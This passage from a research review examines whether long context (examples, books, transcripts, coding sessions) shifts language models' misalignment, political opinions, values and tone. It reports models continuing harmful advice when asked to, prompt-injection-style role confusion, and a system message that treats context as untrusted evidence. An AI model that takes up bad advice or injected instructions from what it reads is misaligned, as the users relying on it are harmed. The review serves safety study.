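For that reason, the 68% is not strong evidence of drift. The roughly 30% for the plain examples is better evidence, because there the model inferred from the layout alone that it should carry on. The polemic resembles the first row of the table if the user only wants a summary. If the user instead asks for a new chapter in the author's voice and then asks about the brother, the model has to work out that the request to continue ended with the chapter.

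### Who appears to be speaking

Summarising a book also puts its ideas into the model's own turns. A slanted summary might affect later answers more than the book itself, because the summary appears to be something the assistant said. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of message role by placing the bad advice either in the assistant's earlier replies or in tool results. They then asked 35 new questions, with or without a request to continue as before. Each figure in the table comes from 105 replies.

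| Model and subject | Assistant's turns: no request | Assistant's turns: request | Tool results: no request | Tool results: request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, investments | 4.8% | 52.4% | 0.0% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sports | 1.0% | 45.7% | 1.0% | 45.7% |
| Grok 4.1, investments | 0.0% | 35.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Grok 4.1, sports | 0.0% | 19.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% |

Without the request, even the assistant's own bad advice had little effect, which is mildly good news about slanted summaries, at least short ones. With the request, Gemini continued the bad advice whether it came from its own earlier replies or from tool results, while Grok, a model from xAI, continued its own replies but largely ignored the tool results. Grok's difference between roles narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance once Liu and colleagues corrected for running several tests, so the evidence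 for it is weaker than the percentages suggest. The judge also undercounted misaligned replies. In a sample of 11 Gemini replies that followed a request, it flagged two, while a human rater flagged all 11. Neither flagged any in the samples without a request.

Models may have trouble telling speakers apart. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined the internal activity of four open models and found that text written like a user's message registered mostly as the user's, even when it was labelled as a tool result. They suggest, but did not test, that an enthusiastic product page might make the model itself more enthusiastic, which would be drift caused by a benign document.

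Retrieval gave similar results to the other tests. Liu and colleagues built a collection of documents, half harmful and half safe, then retrieved eight for each question and gave them to Gemini under two framings. On questions about the documents' own subjects, when the prompt presented the documents as evidence, 1.0% of answers about investments and 2.6% of answers about sports were unsafe. When it asked Gemini to continue their pattern, the figures were 18.8% and 54.5%. On the wider set of questions, the investment documents raised unsafe answers only slightly, from 0% to 4.5% of coherent replies, and the rise was not statistically significant.

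In Liu and colleagues' tests, user messages that contained the bad advice and a request to continue it produced misaligned replies 40% to 56% of the time. Adding a system message that described the material as untrusted evidence reduced this to zero in all four conditions, each with 105 replies. In a related check, the model could still find and use a code that appeared only in the untrusted text, so it was not ignoring the material. The system message changed both the label on the text and the priority of the instructions, so it isn't clear which change prevented the misaligned replies.

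### Models that showed no gap

Some models show no difference between examples and documents because they resist the examples too. In a quick screen, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned replies after either version. Grok 4.1 showed smaller gaps than Gemini, at 10.9 points for investments and 12.5 for false beliefs. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 showed a gap of 6.2 points for false beliefs and almost none for investments. Older open models from the Qwen and Mistral families showed no consistent gap, even with 128 examples, and mostly refused or became incoherent.

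The screen used only 32 replies per condition, so a count of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. This result rules out an effect as large as Gemini's but not one as small as Grok's.

More examples did not always have a stronger effect. With investment advice, Gemini's rate was about 40% for two to eight examples but fell to 9.4% for 32 and 7.8% for 64, as refusals rose. The power law would predict an increase. A long run of reckless advice may make a newer model more likely to refuse, but Liu and colleagues used only one set of items for this test, so the particular examples may also be responsible. The rate for documents stayed at zero throughout.

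### From eight harmful snippets to a whole book

These results suggest that documents do not act like examples, but applying them to the polemic is an extrapolation. The harmful snippets had about 33 words each, so eight would fit on one page and sixty-four would fill about seven, a small fraction of a 300-page book. A weak influence could be undetectable after one page but noticeable after a whole book, especially if the S-shaped curve also applies to documents.

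The snippets were also harmful, which could bias the result in either direction. The model could imitate the bad advice, but the harmful content may also make it more resistant. A model that rejects reckless investment tips might still pick up an essayist's certainty or short sentences from a benign document, because its safety training doesn't target those traits.

The measure was also coarse. Only replies that scored below 30 out of 100 counted as misaligned, so a fall from 95 to 70 would have gone unrecorded. A colder answer about the brother would almost certainly not have counted. Rejections for incoherence hint that the documents did change something. In a test with false beliefs, the judge rejected none of 256 replies as incoherent when the context was empty, but 19 of 256 after the model had read documents. Safe documents led to rejections as well. The judge was stricter about coherence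 than human raters, and the model may have just tried to bring irrelevant documents into its answers. That would still be an effect of reading, which a misalignment rate close to zero does not rule out.

### Transcripts and email threads

Many real documents fall between a book and a set of examples. An interview, a customer-service log or an email thread consists of people taking turns, and it may end with a message that nobody has answered yet. An agent with access to an inbox sees hundreds of these. Even in a benign thread, if a manager has answered forty requests with a brusque no, the forty-first looks very much like a blank for the model to fill in with another brusque no.

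*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model can work out who wrote a message. It can use the markers around the message, or it can use the message's style and meaning. For example, a short instruction looks like a user's, and a block of structured data looks like a tool's. Neither method is fully reliable. A saved chat with another assistant is probably the hardest case, because its replies look like the model's own.

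Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison of examples and documents in four text formats, for both sports and investment advice, using the 35 new questions. Documents produced no misaligned replies in seven of the eight combinations. In the eighth, sports advice formatted as a plain transcript, 12 of 105 replies (11.4%) were misaligned. Investment advice produced none in the same format, so the sports result could be specific to one set of prompts. Coding transcripts are even more like examples of the model's behaviour than plain transcripts are, since the model itself can have written most of the text.

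A manager who asks an agent to answer the forty-first email probably wants the reply to sound like the other forty, so it is appropriate for the model to match the manager's brusque tone in the draft. It becomes drift if the model is equally brusque when the manager then asks it directly how to tell their team about a bereavement.

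## Does long reading change the opinions and values a model expresses?

Liu and colleagues' documents were only about a page long. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six models texts of up to 80,000 words, nearly the length of the polemic, and checked whether the models' political opinions changed.

Each model first answered 51 survey questions, such as whether it supported rent control, stricter gun laws or a ban on single-use plastics. It then read one of 14 benign texts, summarised the parts that captured the text's spirit, and answered the same questions again. Seven of the texts lean conservative, including Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France*, Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind* and *Mandate for Leadership 2025*, a policy programme for a new US government. The other seven lean progressive, including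 Karl Marx's *Capital* and John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*.

In a second arm of the study, the models got only a title and researched the text on the web. The research software often left out full pages for copyright reasons, so these models mostly had excerpts and short summaries in their context.

### How many answers changed

Geng and colleagues counted how many of the models' answers switched sides. They also gave the models small tasks in which the choice of action implied an opinion, and counted how many of those choices changed.

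| Model | Opinions, after reading | Opinions, after research | Tool choices, after reading | Tool choices, after research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 1.7% | 10.1% | 9.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 18.4% | 10.6% | 17.8% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 9.5% | 25.6% | 23.6% |
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 10.8% | 23.3% | 24.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 5.3% | 15.6% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.2% | 10.1% | 9.1% | 8.1% |

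The study's best-known figure, a 54.7% shift for GPT-5, comes from a separate experiment that didn't test reading, so it isn't in this table. In that experiment, another model tried to change GPT-5's mind over ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety requests that some models accepted and others refused. After reading, GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its opinions, though that figure may be too high, because its results for the 14 individual texts average 10.4%.

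The agents' tool choices are a rough guide to their opinions. In one job, an agent at a border checkpoint had to admit or turn away a French business traveller with no documents. It turned the traveller away, and a model judge counted this as support for stricter immigration controls. But an official who wanted looser controls might have done the same because the traveller had no documents.

### How many would have changed anyway?

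Geng and colleagues don't report how often answers switch when a model takes the survey twice without reading anything, so it is unknown how much switching happens by chance. They tested whether the average share of switched answers was above zero, and it was for all four commercial models. But that share can't be negative, so a model whose answers varied at random would pass the same test. In *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary on AIhub, Geng nevertheless takes the result as a sign that the shifts are not noise.

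The opinions a model expresses can also depend on how a question is asked. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tests nine models on 24 political issues, asking about each issue in several ways, including paraphrases and other languages. In 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, the model kept the same position however the question was asked. In the other 98, at least one way of asking produced a different position.

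In Geng and colleagues' study, chance should switch about as many answers after research as after reading, so the switch rate after research is a rough upper limit on the noise. GPT-5 switched only 1.7% of its answers after research, so most of its change after reading is probably real. For Grok 4, at most about 11 of the 27 percentage points could be noise. But for GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek V3.1, the switch rates after reading and after research differ by only 1.4 and 2.1 points. With 714 answers per condition (14 texts and 51 questions), the standard errors of those differences are at least 1.3 and 1.7 points, so chance could explain both.

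The same comparison suggests that much of the change in tool choices may be noise, because most models changed them almost as often after a few excerpts as after a whole book. Grok 4 is probably an exception. Its results for individual texts average 32.5% after reading, well above the 23.3% in the table, and range from 59% to 70% after four of the conservative books.

### The direction of the change

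If answers switched by chance, about as many should also switch after a conservative book as after a progressive one. The next table averages the study's results for individual texts, which cover the four commercial models. The last two columns come from a version of the survey in which the models rated their agreement from 0 to 100. A positive number there means the model moved away from the side it started on.

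| Model | Opinions changed, conservative texts | Opinions changed, progressive texts | Agreement, conservative texts | Agreement, progressive texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 15.1% | 5.6% | +6.1 | −0.5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 27.5% | 9.3% | +13.6 | +2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.4% | 10.6% | +6.2 | +2.1 |
| Grok 4 | 34.2% | 20.2% | +37.4 | −0.2 |

In Geng and colleagues' study, the share of answers Claude switched was 18 percentage points higher after conservative texts than after progressive ones. This is the study's best evidence that reading changes stated opinions, because random wavering would not produce such a gap. The researchers report that reading consistently moved stated opinions towards the text's side. They suggest that conservative texts had more effect because the models had more room to move that way, as only 18% to 41% of their initial answers were conservative.

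The evidence that progressive texts change a model's answers is much weaker. Claude and Gemini switched about as many answers after reading them as after research. Grok switched a fifth of its answers, yet its average agreement hardly moved. The switches could be noise, but the scoring could also hide a real shift. Suppose a model starts with 20 conservative answers and 30 progressive ones, and a book moves all 50 ten points to the left. Each of the 20 scores +10 because it moved away from its starting side, and each of the 30 scores −10. The average is −2, even though every answer moved ten points left.

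Geng and colleagues tested whether the amount of text matters by giving the commercial models 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens from two conservative and two progressive texts. With the conservative texts, more opinions generally changed as the models read more, up to 80,000 tokens. With the progressive texts, opinions changed early or not at all. The researchers had picked texts that produced observable changes, so the results may overstate the typical effect. The test also had no filler control, so it can't show that length itself matters.

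### Removing the most relevant sentences

A book might change a model's opinion on gun control simply because it discusses gun control. To test this, Geng and colleagues used software that scores similarity in meaning to find the sentences in each book closest to each survey topic. They then either blanked out those sentences or gave the model only those sentences. The table shows how many opinions changed.

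| What the model read | Grok 4, conservative | Grok 4, progressive | DeepSeek V3.1, conservative | DeepSeek V3.1, progressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 90.0% | 70.0% | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| Text without the 10 closest sentences | 86.7% | 73.3% | 16.6% | 10.0% |
| Text without the 200 closest sentences | 90.0% | 53.4% | 6.7% | 27.8% |
| Only the 10 closest sentences | 76.7% | 63.3% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
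| Only the 200 closest sentences | 90.0% | 73.3% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

Removing the sentences did not reliably eliminate the shift. Geng and colleagues conclude that the shift comes mainly from the text's overall framing rather than from specific information about the topic.

That is a lot to conclude from a test with six texts, ten questions and two models. Each percentage comes from about 30 answers, so DeepSeek's fall from 16.7% to 6.7% is a difference of three answers. The ten questions also can't have been typical, because Grok changed 90% of its answers to them after reading conservative texts, while no single book changed more than 51% of Grok's answers to the full survey.

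The bottom two rows also fit poorly with the conclusion. For Grok, the 200 closest sentences had as much effect as the whole book, and even the closest ten had most of that effect. The relevant sentences alone were enough to change its opinions, and so was the rest of the book without them. The simplest explanation is that the same outlook recurs throughout a book. Two hundred 20-word sentences are 4,000 words, or 5% of an 80,000-word text, and the other 95% still supports that outlook. A passage on the dangers of rapid reform is relevant to rent control even if it doesn't mention rent, and Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their method could miss that kind of relevance.

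If ten sentences can cause most of the change in a model's opinions, some of that change may not be an effect of long reading. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that the wording of a single question can shift a model's political position. Politically loaded terms moved answers towards the side that uses them, and assumptions built into the question moved answers about 1.4 times as far. A book by a politically committed author contains many such terms and assumptions.

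### Text that has nothing to do with the question

The loan to the brother is not a political question, and a book about cars contains no argument about it. Studies of unrelated context are therefore closer to that example, though none of the ones below used a book.

Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues reported this effect in 2023. In *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, they gave GPT-3.5 two questionnaires that psychologists use to measure values. One covers ten personal values, such as benevolence and security, and the other covers six cultural ones. Before each question, the model saw the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article on one of six kinds of music, from gospel to heavy metal. In other versions, the question came at the end of a chat about a topic such as chess or grammar, or appeared inside code or a configuration file. The researchers repeated each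 questionnaire with 50 orderings of the answer options.

The chats and the text formats significantly changed the model's scores on all 16 values, and the music paragraphs changed 13. For example, the model scored lower on benevolence when the questions were written as C++ code than when they were asked in a chat. These differences were larger than those caused by reordering the answer options. But the results come from a March 2023 model and from questionnaires, which are a poor guide to the advice a model would give.

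A later experiment suggests the opposite. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes and ranked each model's preferences from its choices. The preferences stayed coherent when the researchers put unrelated, inert text before the questions as a control, rephrased the questions, or translated them into seven languages.

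The two experiments used different models and different types of question, and either difference could explain the disagreement. A ranking can also look stable overall while many of its items change position. In Trhlik and colleagues' data, a model's rankings of 50 outcomes in different settings had an average correlation of 0.96, but 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. Everyone ranks saving a life above being in debt, and agreement on such easy comparisons keeps the correlation high.

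Kumar, Flint and colleagues compared related and unrelated text directly in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026). They asked five small open models to choose "he" or "she" in 360 sentences, such as one about a mechanic telling a customer that a repair is finished. Adding an earlier sentence that called the customer "her" made the models more likely to call the mechanic "she", although the added sentence gave no information about the mechanic. Unrelated sentences without pronouns had a smaller effect in most of the models.

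In 19% to 52% of sentence pairs, depending on the model, the earlier pronoun affected the choice in a way that simple repetition could not explain. The test measured gender assumptions, not values, but it suggests that text can influence an answer without being evidence for it, as long as it resembles the question in some way. So the polemic might affect the answer to the loan question if it has a chapter on what families owe each other, even if that chapter is only about lifts to school.

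### Tasks and situations

A model usually reads a document as part of a task, and the task may change the values it expresses more than the document does. Trhlik and colleagues tested the effect of the task with five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, and more than 1.2 million choices between two options. The model made each choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog, or with no task.

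In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on matters such as which has the more interesting culture or the higher life expectancy. The rankings differed significantly in 37% of comparisons between two tasks. To see whether ordinary noise could explain this, Trhlik and colleagues ran checks on Llama 3.3 70B, whose rankings also differed between tasks in 37% of comparisons. Paraphrasing the question produced significant differences in only 10% of comparisons, and changing the randomness of the model's word choice did so in 5%, about what chance alone would give.

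The other experiment estimated how models trade one outcome against another. If a model's choices imply a value of 6 for one outcome and 2 for another, its exchange rate between them is 3 to 1. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. Some of that gap must be estimation error, because the highest of five imperfect estimates always exceeds the lowest. Exchange rates in any two settings typically differed by a factor of 1.55.

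These changes are not necessarily drift, because a model asked to write a video blog is being asked to speak as the person in the video, who may well have different preferences from the model's own. But the results do undermine the idea of a neutral baseline. With no task, the models wrote in a formal, heavily hedged style and leaned further towards rich countries than they did on average across settings. A drift experiment that compares a book with an empty context therefore compares two particular settings, neither of which shows the model's values in general.

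In *PTCBench*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead told four models and two agent systems that they were in a particular situation, such as being in a bar or having just divorced or lost a job. They then gave them a standard personality test with a maximum of 60 points per trait. GPT-4o-mini's neuroticism score rose by 11.6 points after "divorce" and its extraversion score fell by 10.3. The size of the effect in other models is less certain. For Claude Sonnet 4, Yu and colleagues describe changes of more than 12 points after a divorce, but their summary table gives an average of 0.07.

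The prompts explicitly told the models to take the situation into account, so a model that answered as a divorced person was following instructions. A book contains no such instruction, but an agent that handles email will come across a redundancy letter that begins much like the prompts ("you have lost your job"), and it has to recognise that "you" refers to someone else. None of these experiments tested whether a model would recognise this.

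### Is the model just updating on good arguments?

Some of these changes might be desirable. A person who reads Burke carefully and becomes more cautious about reform has not lost their character, and a model that no book could influence would be dogmatic. In the AIhub summary, Geng asks which beliefs should change over time and which should stay fixed. In *MillStone*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) decline to say how open-minded a model should be, because users who agree with an argument will want the model to accept it and others will not.

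The objection explains much of what Geng and colleagues found. The models' opinions moved towards the side the book argued for, and with conservative texts they moved further as the models read more. GPT-5 changed most after reading *Mandate for Leadership*, which makes detailed policy proposals. It changed only one of 51 answers after reading Burke, who died in 1797 and didn't address most of the questions.

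Triedman and Shmatikov's results also look partly like reasonable updating. They asked nine models neutrally worded questions about 107 disputed issues and supplied arguments written by people. The models changed their position on many issues but not all. In 39% of model-issue pairs, the model had taken the same side at least 95% of the time before seeing any arguments. Every model they tested on the full set had some issues on which even one-sided arguments didn't move it, as one would hope when a model with firm views reads a few paragraphs of opposition.

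But reasonable updating has a rule that Geng and colleagues' results seem to break. A reader's present confidence should equal the average of what it expects to be after reading:

*confidence now = (chance the book is strong × confidence after a strong book) + (chance it is weak × confidence after a weak book)*

Four models each read seven conservative texts, and all 28 average changes in agreement were away from the models' starting side, which was mostly the progressive one. Some of the texts should have left the models more progressive, because a poor case from a determined opponent is mild evidence that no better case exists. Suppose a model is 80% confident that rent control is a good idea and is about to read a book against it. If the book is equally likely to be strong or weak, and a strong one would lower the model's confidence to 70%, a weak one should raise it to 90%, since 0.5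 × 70 + 0.5 × 90 = 80.

Having a book in the context probably gave one side's arguments extra weight. The rule assumes an ideal reader, and real readers can learn from an argument they had never thought through, but that is a weak defence of the changes here. The ideas of Burke, Marx and Rawls almost certainly appeared many times in the models' training data, yet Grok 4 changed half its political opinions after reading a single book, the philosopher Roger Scruton's *Conservatism*. It is hard to see what it could have learned that justified changing so many at once.

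Models can also be swayed by how many documents take one side. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *Factual Yet One-Sided* that the positions four models took on controversial questions followed the share of one-sided documents among those available to them, even though the documents were factually correct. A careful reader would ask why so many documents agreed before treating their number as evidence.

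Updating explains even less when the text favors neither side overall. Claude Opus 4 refused to take a position on gun control 83% of the time when it had no arguments to read. Triedman and Shmatikov found that it refused far less often on such topics when the context contained any arguments, even equal numbers for and against. Balanced arguments give no reason to pick a side, so they must have changed the model's willingness to state an opinion, which is part of its register. In four models, one-sided arguments on some issues moved the model away from the side they supported. Updating can't explain that, or why a question in C++ made GPT-3.5 less benevolent.

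The two explanations make different predictions about books, which nobody has yet compared. If a model is weighing arguments, a well-argued book should change its opinions more than a badly argued one with the same slant, and mainly on the subjects the book discusses. The model should also be able to identify the arguments that changed its opinions. The sample prompts in Geng and colleagues' study require a reason before each answer, so a researcher could start by counting how many of those reasons come from the book.

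## Does a model's tone change after long reading?

A change of tone is easier to classify as drift than a change of opinion. The polemic might give a model a reason to change its mind about parking, but no reason to answer a question about the user's brother in short, scornful sentences.

### Picking up the other speaker's style

People in conversation tend to pick up each other's way of talking, such as turn length and how often they say "not", which linguists call convergence. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) tested whether language models do the same. They took two-person conversations from film scripts, radio interviews and everyday English dialogues, and had 16 Gemma and Llama models fill in one speaker's part from the sixth turn onwards.

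They then measured how closely each reply resembled the turn just before it. For length, they used this formula:

*similarity = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)*

Here a and b are the lengths of the two turns. A 20-word reply to a 30-word turn scores 0.8, and a 90-word reply to the same turn scores 0.5. They applied the same formula to function words (pronouns, articles, negations and other small words) and also counted how many names and other words the reply repeated.

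Pairing 16 models with three sets of conversations gave 48 combinations. In 81% of them, the models' replies were closer in length to the previous turn than randomly chosen replies were, and in all of them the models repeated more names. The models matched the previous turn more closely than the original human speaker had in 63% of combinations for length and 79% for vocabulary. Models with assistant training mostly matched the previous turn less closely than the same models without it, although they repeated more names.

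Real conversations show the same tendency. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) analysed conversations between ChatGPT and its users in eight languages. The score for each kind of word is the chance that a reply contains it when the previous message did, minus the chance that a reply contains it overall. For example, if 50% of all ChatGPT's replies contained a negation, but 71% of its replies to messages with a negation did, it would score 0.21, which is about its real score in English. The table shows the English averages.

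| Who is adapting to whom | Function words | Nouns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to its users | 0.068 | 0.442 |
| Users to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| People to each other, everyday dialogues | 0.036 | 0.132 |
| People to each other, technical support chats | 0.020 to 0.022 | 0.103 to 0.104 |

The noun score partly reflects the subject, since a useful answer to a question about a contract will usually contain the word "contract". Function words are better evidence of style, and on these ChatGPT converged about twice as much as its users did. This difference held in all eight languages. However, these conversations used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old.

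Blevins also checked whether convergence grew over conversations of up to ten exchanges, and found no consistent trend. Most scores stayed flat, while some rose and some fell. Even at a steady rate of matching, two speakers could still grow more alike, because each reply starts from a style that has already shifted.

All of this concerns the person the model is talking to, who is not the author of the polemic. Blevins and colleagues suggest that models converge because pre-training consists largely of complete documents by a single author, in which the next sentence usually sounds like the last. If so, a 300-page book by one author should strongly influence a model's style. But they found that, on most measures, a model's first reply was closer to the earlier turns of the speaker it was replacing than to the other speaker's. A model that distinguishes two speakers' styles in a dialogue may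 also keep its own style distinct from an author's. The study used continuation framing by instructing models to continue the conversation, so its results apply more to a request for a new chapter than to a summary followed by a question.

### An anxiety questionnaire after a traumatic story

An older experiment did use passages of text, though very short ones. In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 a standard 20-item questionnaire on how anxious a person feels at the moment, with items such as "I am tense". Total scores range from 20 to 80. In people, a score up to 37 means little or no anxiety, and 45 or more means high anxiety.

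GPT-4 averaged 30.8 with nothing else in its context. When it answered each item after reading one of five first-person accounts of a traumatic event, each about 300 words long, its average rose to 67.8, ranging from 61.6 after a car accident to 77.2 after a military story. When a relaxation exercise of similar length followed the story, the average fell to 44.4. Neutral text raised the score less than any of the stories did, and when it followed a story, it lowered the score less than any of the exercises did.

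Ben-Zion and colleagues call "state anxiety" a metaphor for the model's answers, and say that language models don't experience emotions as people do. Even as a metaphor, the score is ambiguous, because GPT-4 could have been describing the narrator of the story it had read. Its context held a story in which "I" had nearly died, followed by the statement "I am tense", and it had to answer about its "current state". Similarly, the models that Yu and colleagues told about a divorce may have answered as a divorced person. The effect of the exercises fits this reading, because a narrator who has just done a breathing exercise would be calmer.

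Under the two readings, a model that has only answered on the narrator's behalf should return to its usual manner when the user asks about something else, while a model whose own register has changed should not. Ben-Zion and colleagues measured only questionnaire answers, so their results can't show which reading is right. They tested one model between November 2023 and March 2024, and the University of Zurich has acknowledged that it is still unknown whether the findings apply to other models and to longer conversations. The study is of historical interest as an early sign that a page of text could change a model's description of itself, but it provides very little evidence about the advice a current model would give after reading a sad novel.

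### Questions in the middle of a coding session

Ding and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence about tone in long contexts. They first published results from three real work sessions in May 2026, and later extended the collection to 57 sessions donated by 29 people. These people had used Claude Code or Codex, coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, though not always for coding. At chosen points in a session, the researchers made a copy and used it to ask the model one of 25 short questions about itself, such as "Are we friends?" or "Do you ever get tired?" They first told the model to set the coding task aside for an unrelated question.

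The control was filler with the same length and turn structure as the real session. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored every answer from 0 to 3 without knowing which context came before it. Here are example answers to a question about the model's favourite programming language.

| Score | Label | What the answer said |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Fully assistant | It has no preferences "in the way humans do", but can describe several languages |
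| 2 | Mostly assistant | The same disclaimer, then that Python "fascinates" it |
| 1 | Partial | Python, "for very pragmatic reasons in this research context" |
| 0 | Drifted | Python, because "the feedback loop is instant" |

The drift gap is the average score after filler minus the average after the real session, so a positive gap means the model hedged less after the real session than after filler. The main measure uses five questions about coding, including the one above.

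Ding and colleagues tested 23 models at up to 12 points in one 9,643-step session. For 17 models, the average score changed by at least 0.30. The table shows a selection.

| Model | After filler | After the session | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (one point only) | 2.40 | 1.40 | +1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | +0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.47 | 0.83 | +0.63 |
| GPT-5 | 2.37 | 2.08 | +0.28 |
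| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

Neither the developer nor the use of step-by-step reasoning predicted the size of the gap. Two models with almost no gap also behaved very differently. Llama hedged in both conditions, while Opus 4.1 stated preferences freely even after filler, so its hedging could hardly decrease. A gap near zero therefore shows that the session barely changed how reserved a model was, not that the model was reserved.

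Several checks support the result. Factual questions, such as what 7 times 8 is, produced no gap in 21 of 22 models. Sonnet 4.5 still had a gap of 1.18 late in the session without the opening line about setting the task aside, so that line wasn't the cause. Simple text statistics also distinguished the answers the judge had scored as drifted, which were longer and had more paragraph breaks and more phrases like "I love" and "I find".

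At each point, the models saw only about 30,000 characters of the session (roughly 7,500 tokens, or fewer than twenty printed pages), which is less than one might expect from the step count. The polemic is more than fifteen times as long. In a separate check with full-length sessions, the gap changed by 0.01 from start to end, but the uncertainty was nearly ±0.2.

The shift also came early. Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after the first step of the session, Haiku 4.5 reached 0.64 by step 5, and Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.68 by step 25. This looks more like a model detecting what kind of text it is in and adjusting its manner to suit than a character slowly wearing away over hours of work.

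### Longer answers and broken formats

A change in tone can be a practical nuisance as well as a matter of taste. Ding and colleagues gave models short tasks with strict format rules and compared the length of their answers after the real session and after filler. The table shows the results for Sonnet 4.6 late in the main session.

| Required form | Length compared with filler | Effect of the session |
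|---|---|---|
| One word, yes or no | 1.0 times | None |
| One command, no introduction | 13.8 times | Much longer answers |
| One sentence | 0.8 times | Answers turned to the session's subject |
| An exact piece of JSON, a data format | 1.0 times | None |

The session changed the answer only where the rule left some freedom. In the task that required a single command, all four Claude models followed the rule less often after the session and wrote much more. Models from other companies did neither. Even when both answers followed the rule, Claude's answers after a real session were 4.5 to 7.3 times as long, depending on the session.

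Opus 4.1 was one of those four models. The session made its commands longer even though its answers about itself had not changed. Hedging and brevity are both part of register, but they don't necessarily change together, so a company that tested only one could miss a problem with the other.

Recent context also has benefits. Three models chose the next tool call in the main session more accurately after reading the session's actual history than after reading an unrelated session with a GPT model. Most of the benefit for Sonnet 4.6 came where the earlier work was of the same type as the next step, so the model was using relevant information, as it should. But the evidence is weak because many attempts produced no usable tool call. When Ding and colleagues counted those attempts as failures, the improvement was statistically significant for only one of the three models.

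### Compaction did not reset the tone

Compaction replaces most of the session with a summary, but across 169 compactions the average gap changed by only −0.03 (95% interval −0.07 to +0.02). The researchers had treated any change smaller than 0.08 as negligible, so this is good evidence that compaction neither restores the hedged tone nor weakens it further.

This is weaker evidence about the effect of a summary alone. In the main session, Ding and colleagues asked their questions 100 steps after each compaction, when the context already held plenty of new work. At the beginning, Haiku 4.5 had changed its tone after only 5 steps and Sonnet 4.6 after 25, so compaction could have briefly reset their tone without this test detecting it. An experimenter would have to ask about the brother immediately after compaction to find out whether a summary of the polemic conveys its author's scorn.

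### Newer models

In July 2026, Ding and colleagues tested three newer models and retested Haiku 4.5. In September, they tested three more new models. The figures below come from the same five questions, and the same judge scored the answers.

| Model | Tested | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | July | +0.62 |
| GPT-5.5 | July | +0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | July | +0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July | +0.04 |
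| Claude Opus 5 | September | +1.20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | +0.16 |
| GPT-6 | September | +0.01 |

The gap nearly vanished between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6, but it grew from almost nothing to the largest in the study between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Opus 5 had a positive gap in all ten test sessions, with a 95% interval of 1.07 to 1.32, so the result does not come from a single session. The gap has not steadily shrunk or grown in newer models, and a result for one version is a poor guide to the next.

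### How much of the gap is drift?

When Ding and colleagues ran Sonnet 5 on all 57 sessions, the average gap was only 0.165 on the three-point scale. The interval, from 0.13 to 0.20, excludes zero, but a reader comparing two answers would rarely notice a difference of that size. Either the main session was unusually likely to show drift, or the models in the first test were unusually prone to it.

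The judges disagreed about whether there was a gap. The 0.165 figure comes from Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores. When five judges scored the answers, their estimates ranged from −0.116 to +0.166, with a combined estimate of +0.037. The lowest estimate came from a GPT judge, whose scores showed Sonnet 5 hedging slightly more after the real sessions than after filler. The judges did agree on which models had larger gaps than others.

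Large gaps depend much less on the choice of judge. GPT-5 rescored 190 answers from the first test, and the average gap was 0.32 with either judge. For Haiku 4.5, the two judges' scores gave gaps of +0.80 and −0.20, but each figure came from only five answers per condition. With 25 versions of each question, the gaps were 0.90 and 0.82, so Haiku's change of tone is fairly secure. Fable 5.1's gap of 0.16 deserves little confidence until other judges have scored it, because the judges disagreed about a gap of similar size for Sonnet 5.

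The choice of control affects the result at least as much as the choice of judge. The real sessions lowered the score by 0.68 compared with an empty context, but by only 0.20 compared with meaningless text of the same length. Meaningless text therefore produced about 70% of the drop. A user who asks a personal question at the end of a working day sees the full drop of 0.68, but only a small part of it is due to the content of the work.

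Even that part has little to do with the particular session. When Ding and colleagues shuffled a session or replaced it with an unrelated one, the scores stayed within 0.02 of those after the original. They conclude that the kind of content matters, not the history, which fits with the early onset. If they are right, "drift" is a slightly misleading word, because it suggests gradual movement and there was hardly any. The gap even declined slightly between the first and last thirds of the sessions.

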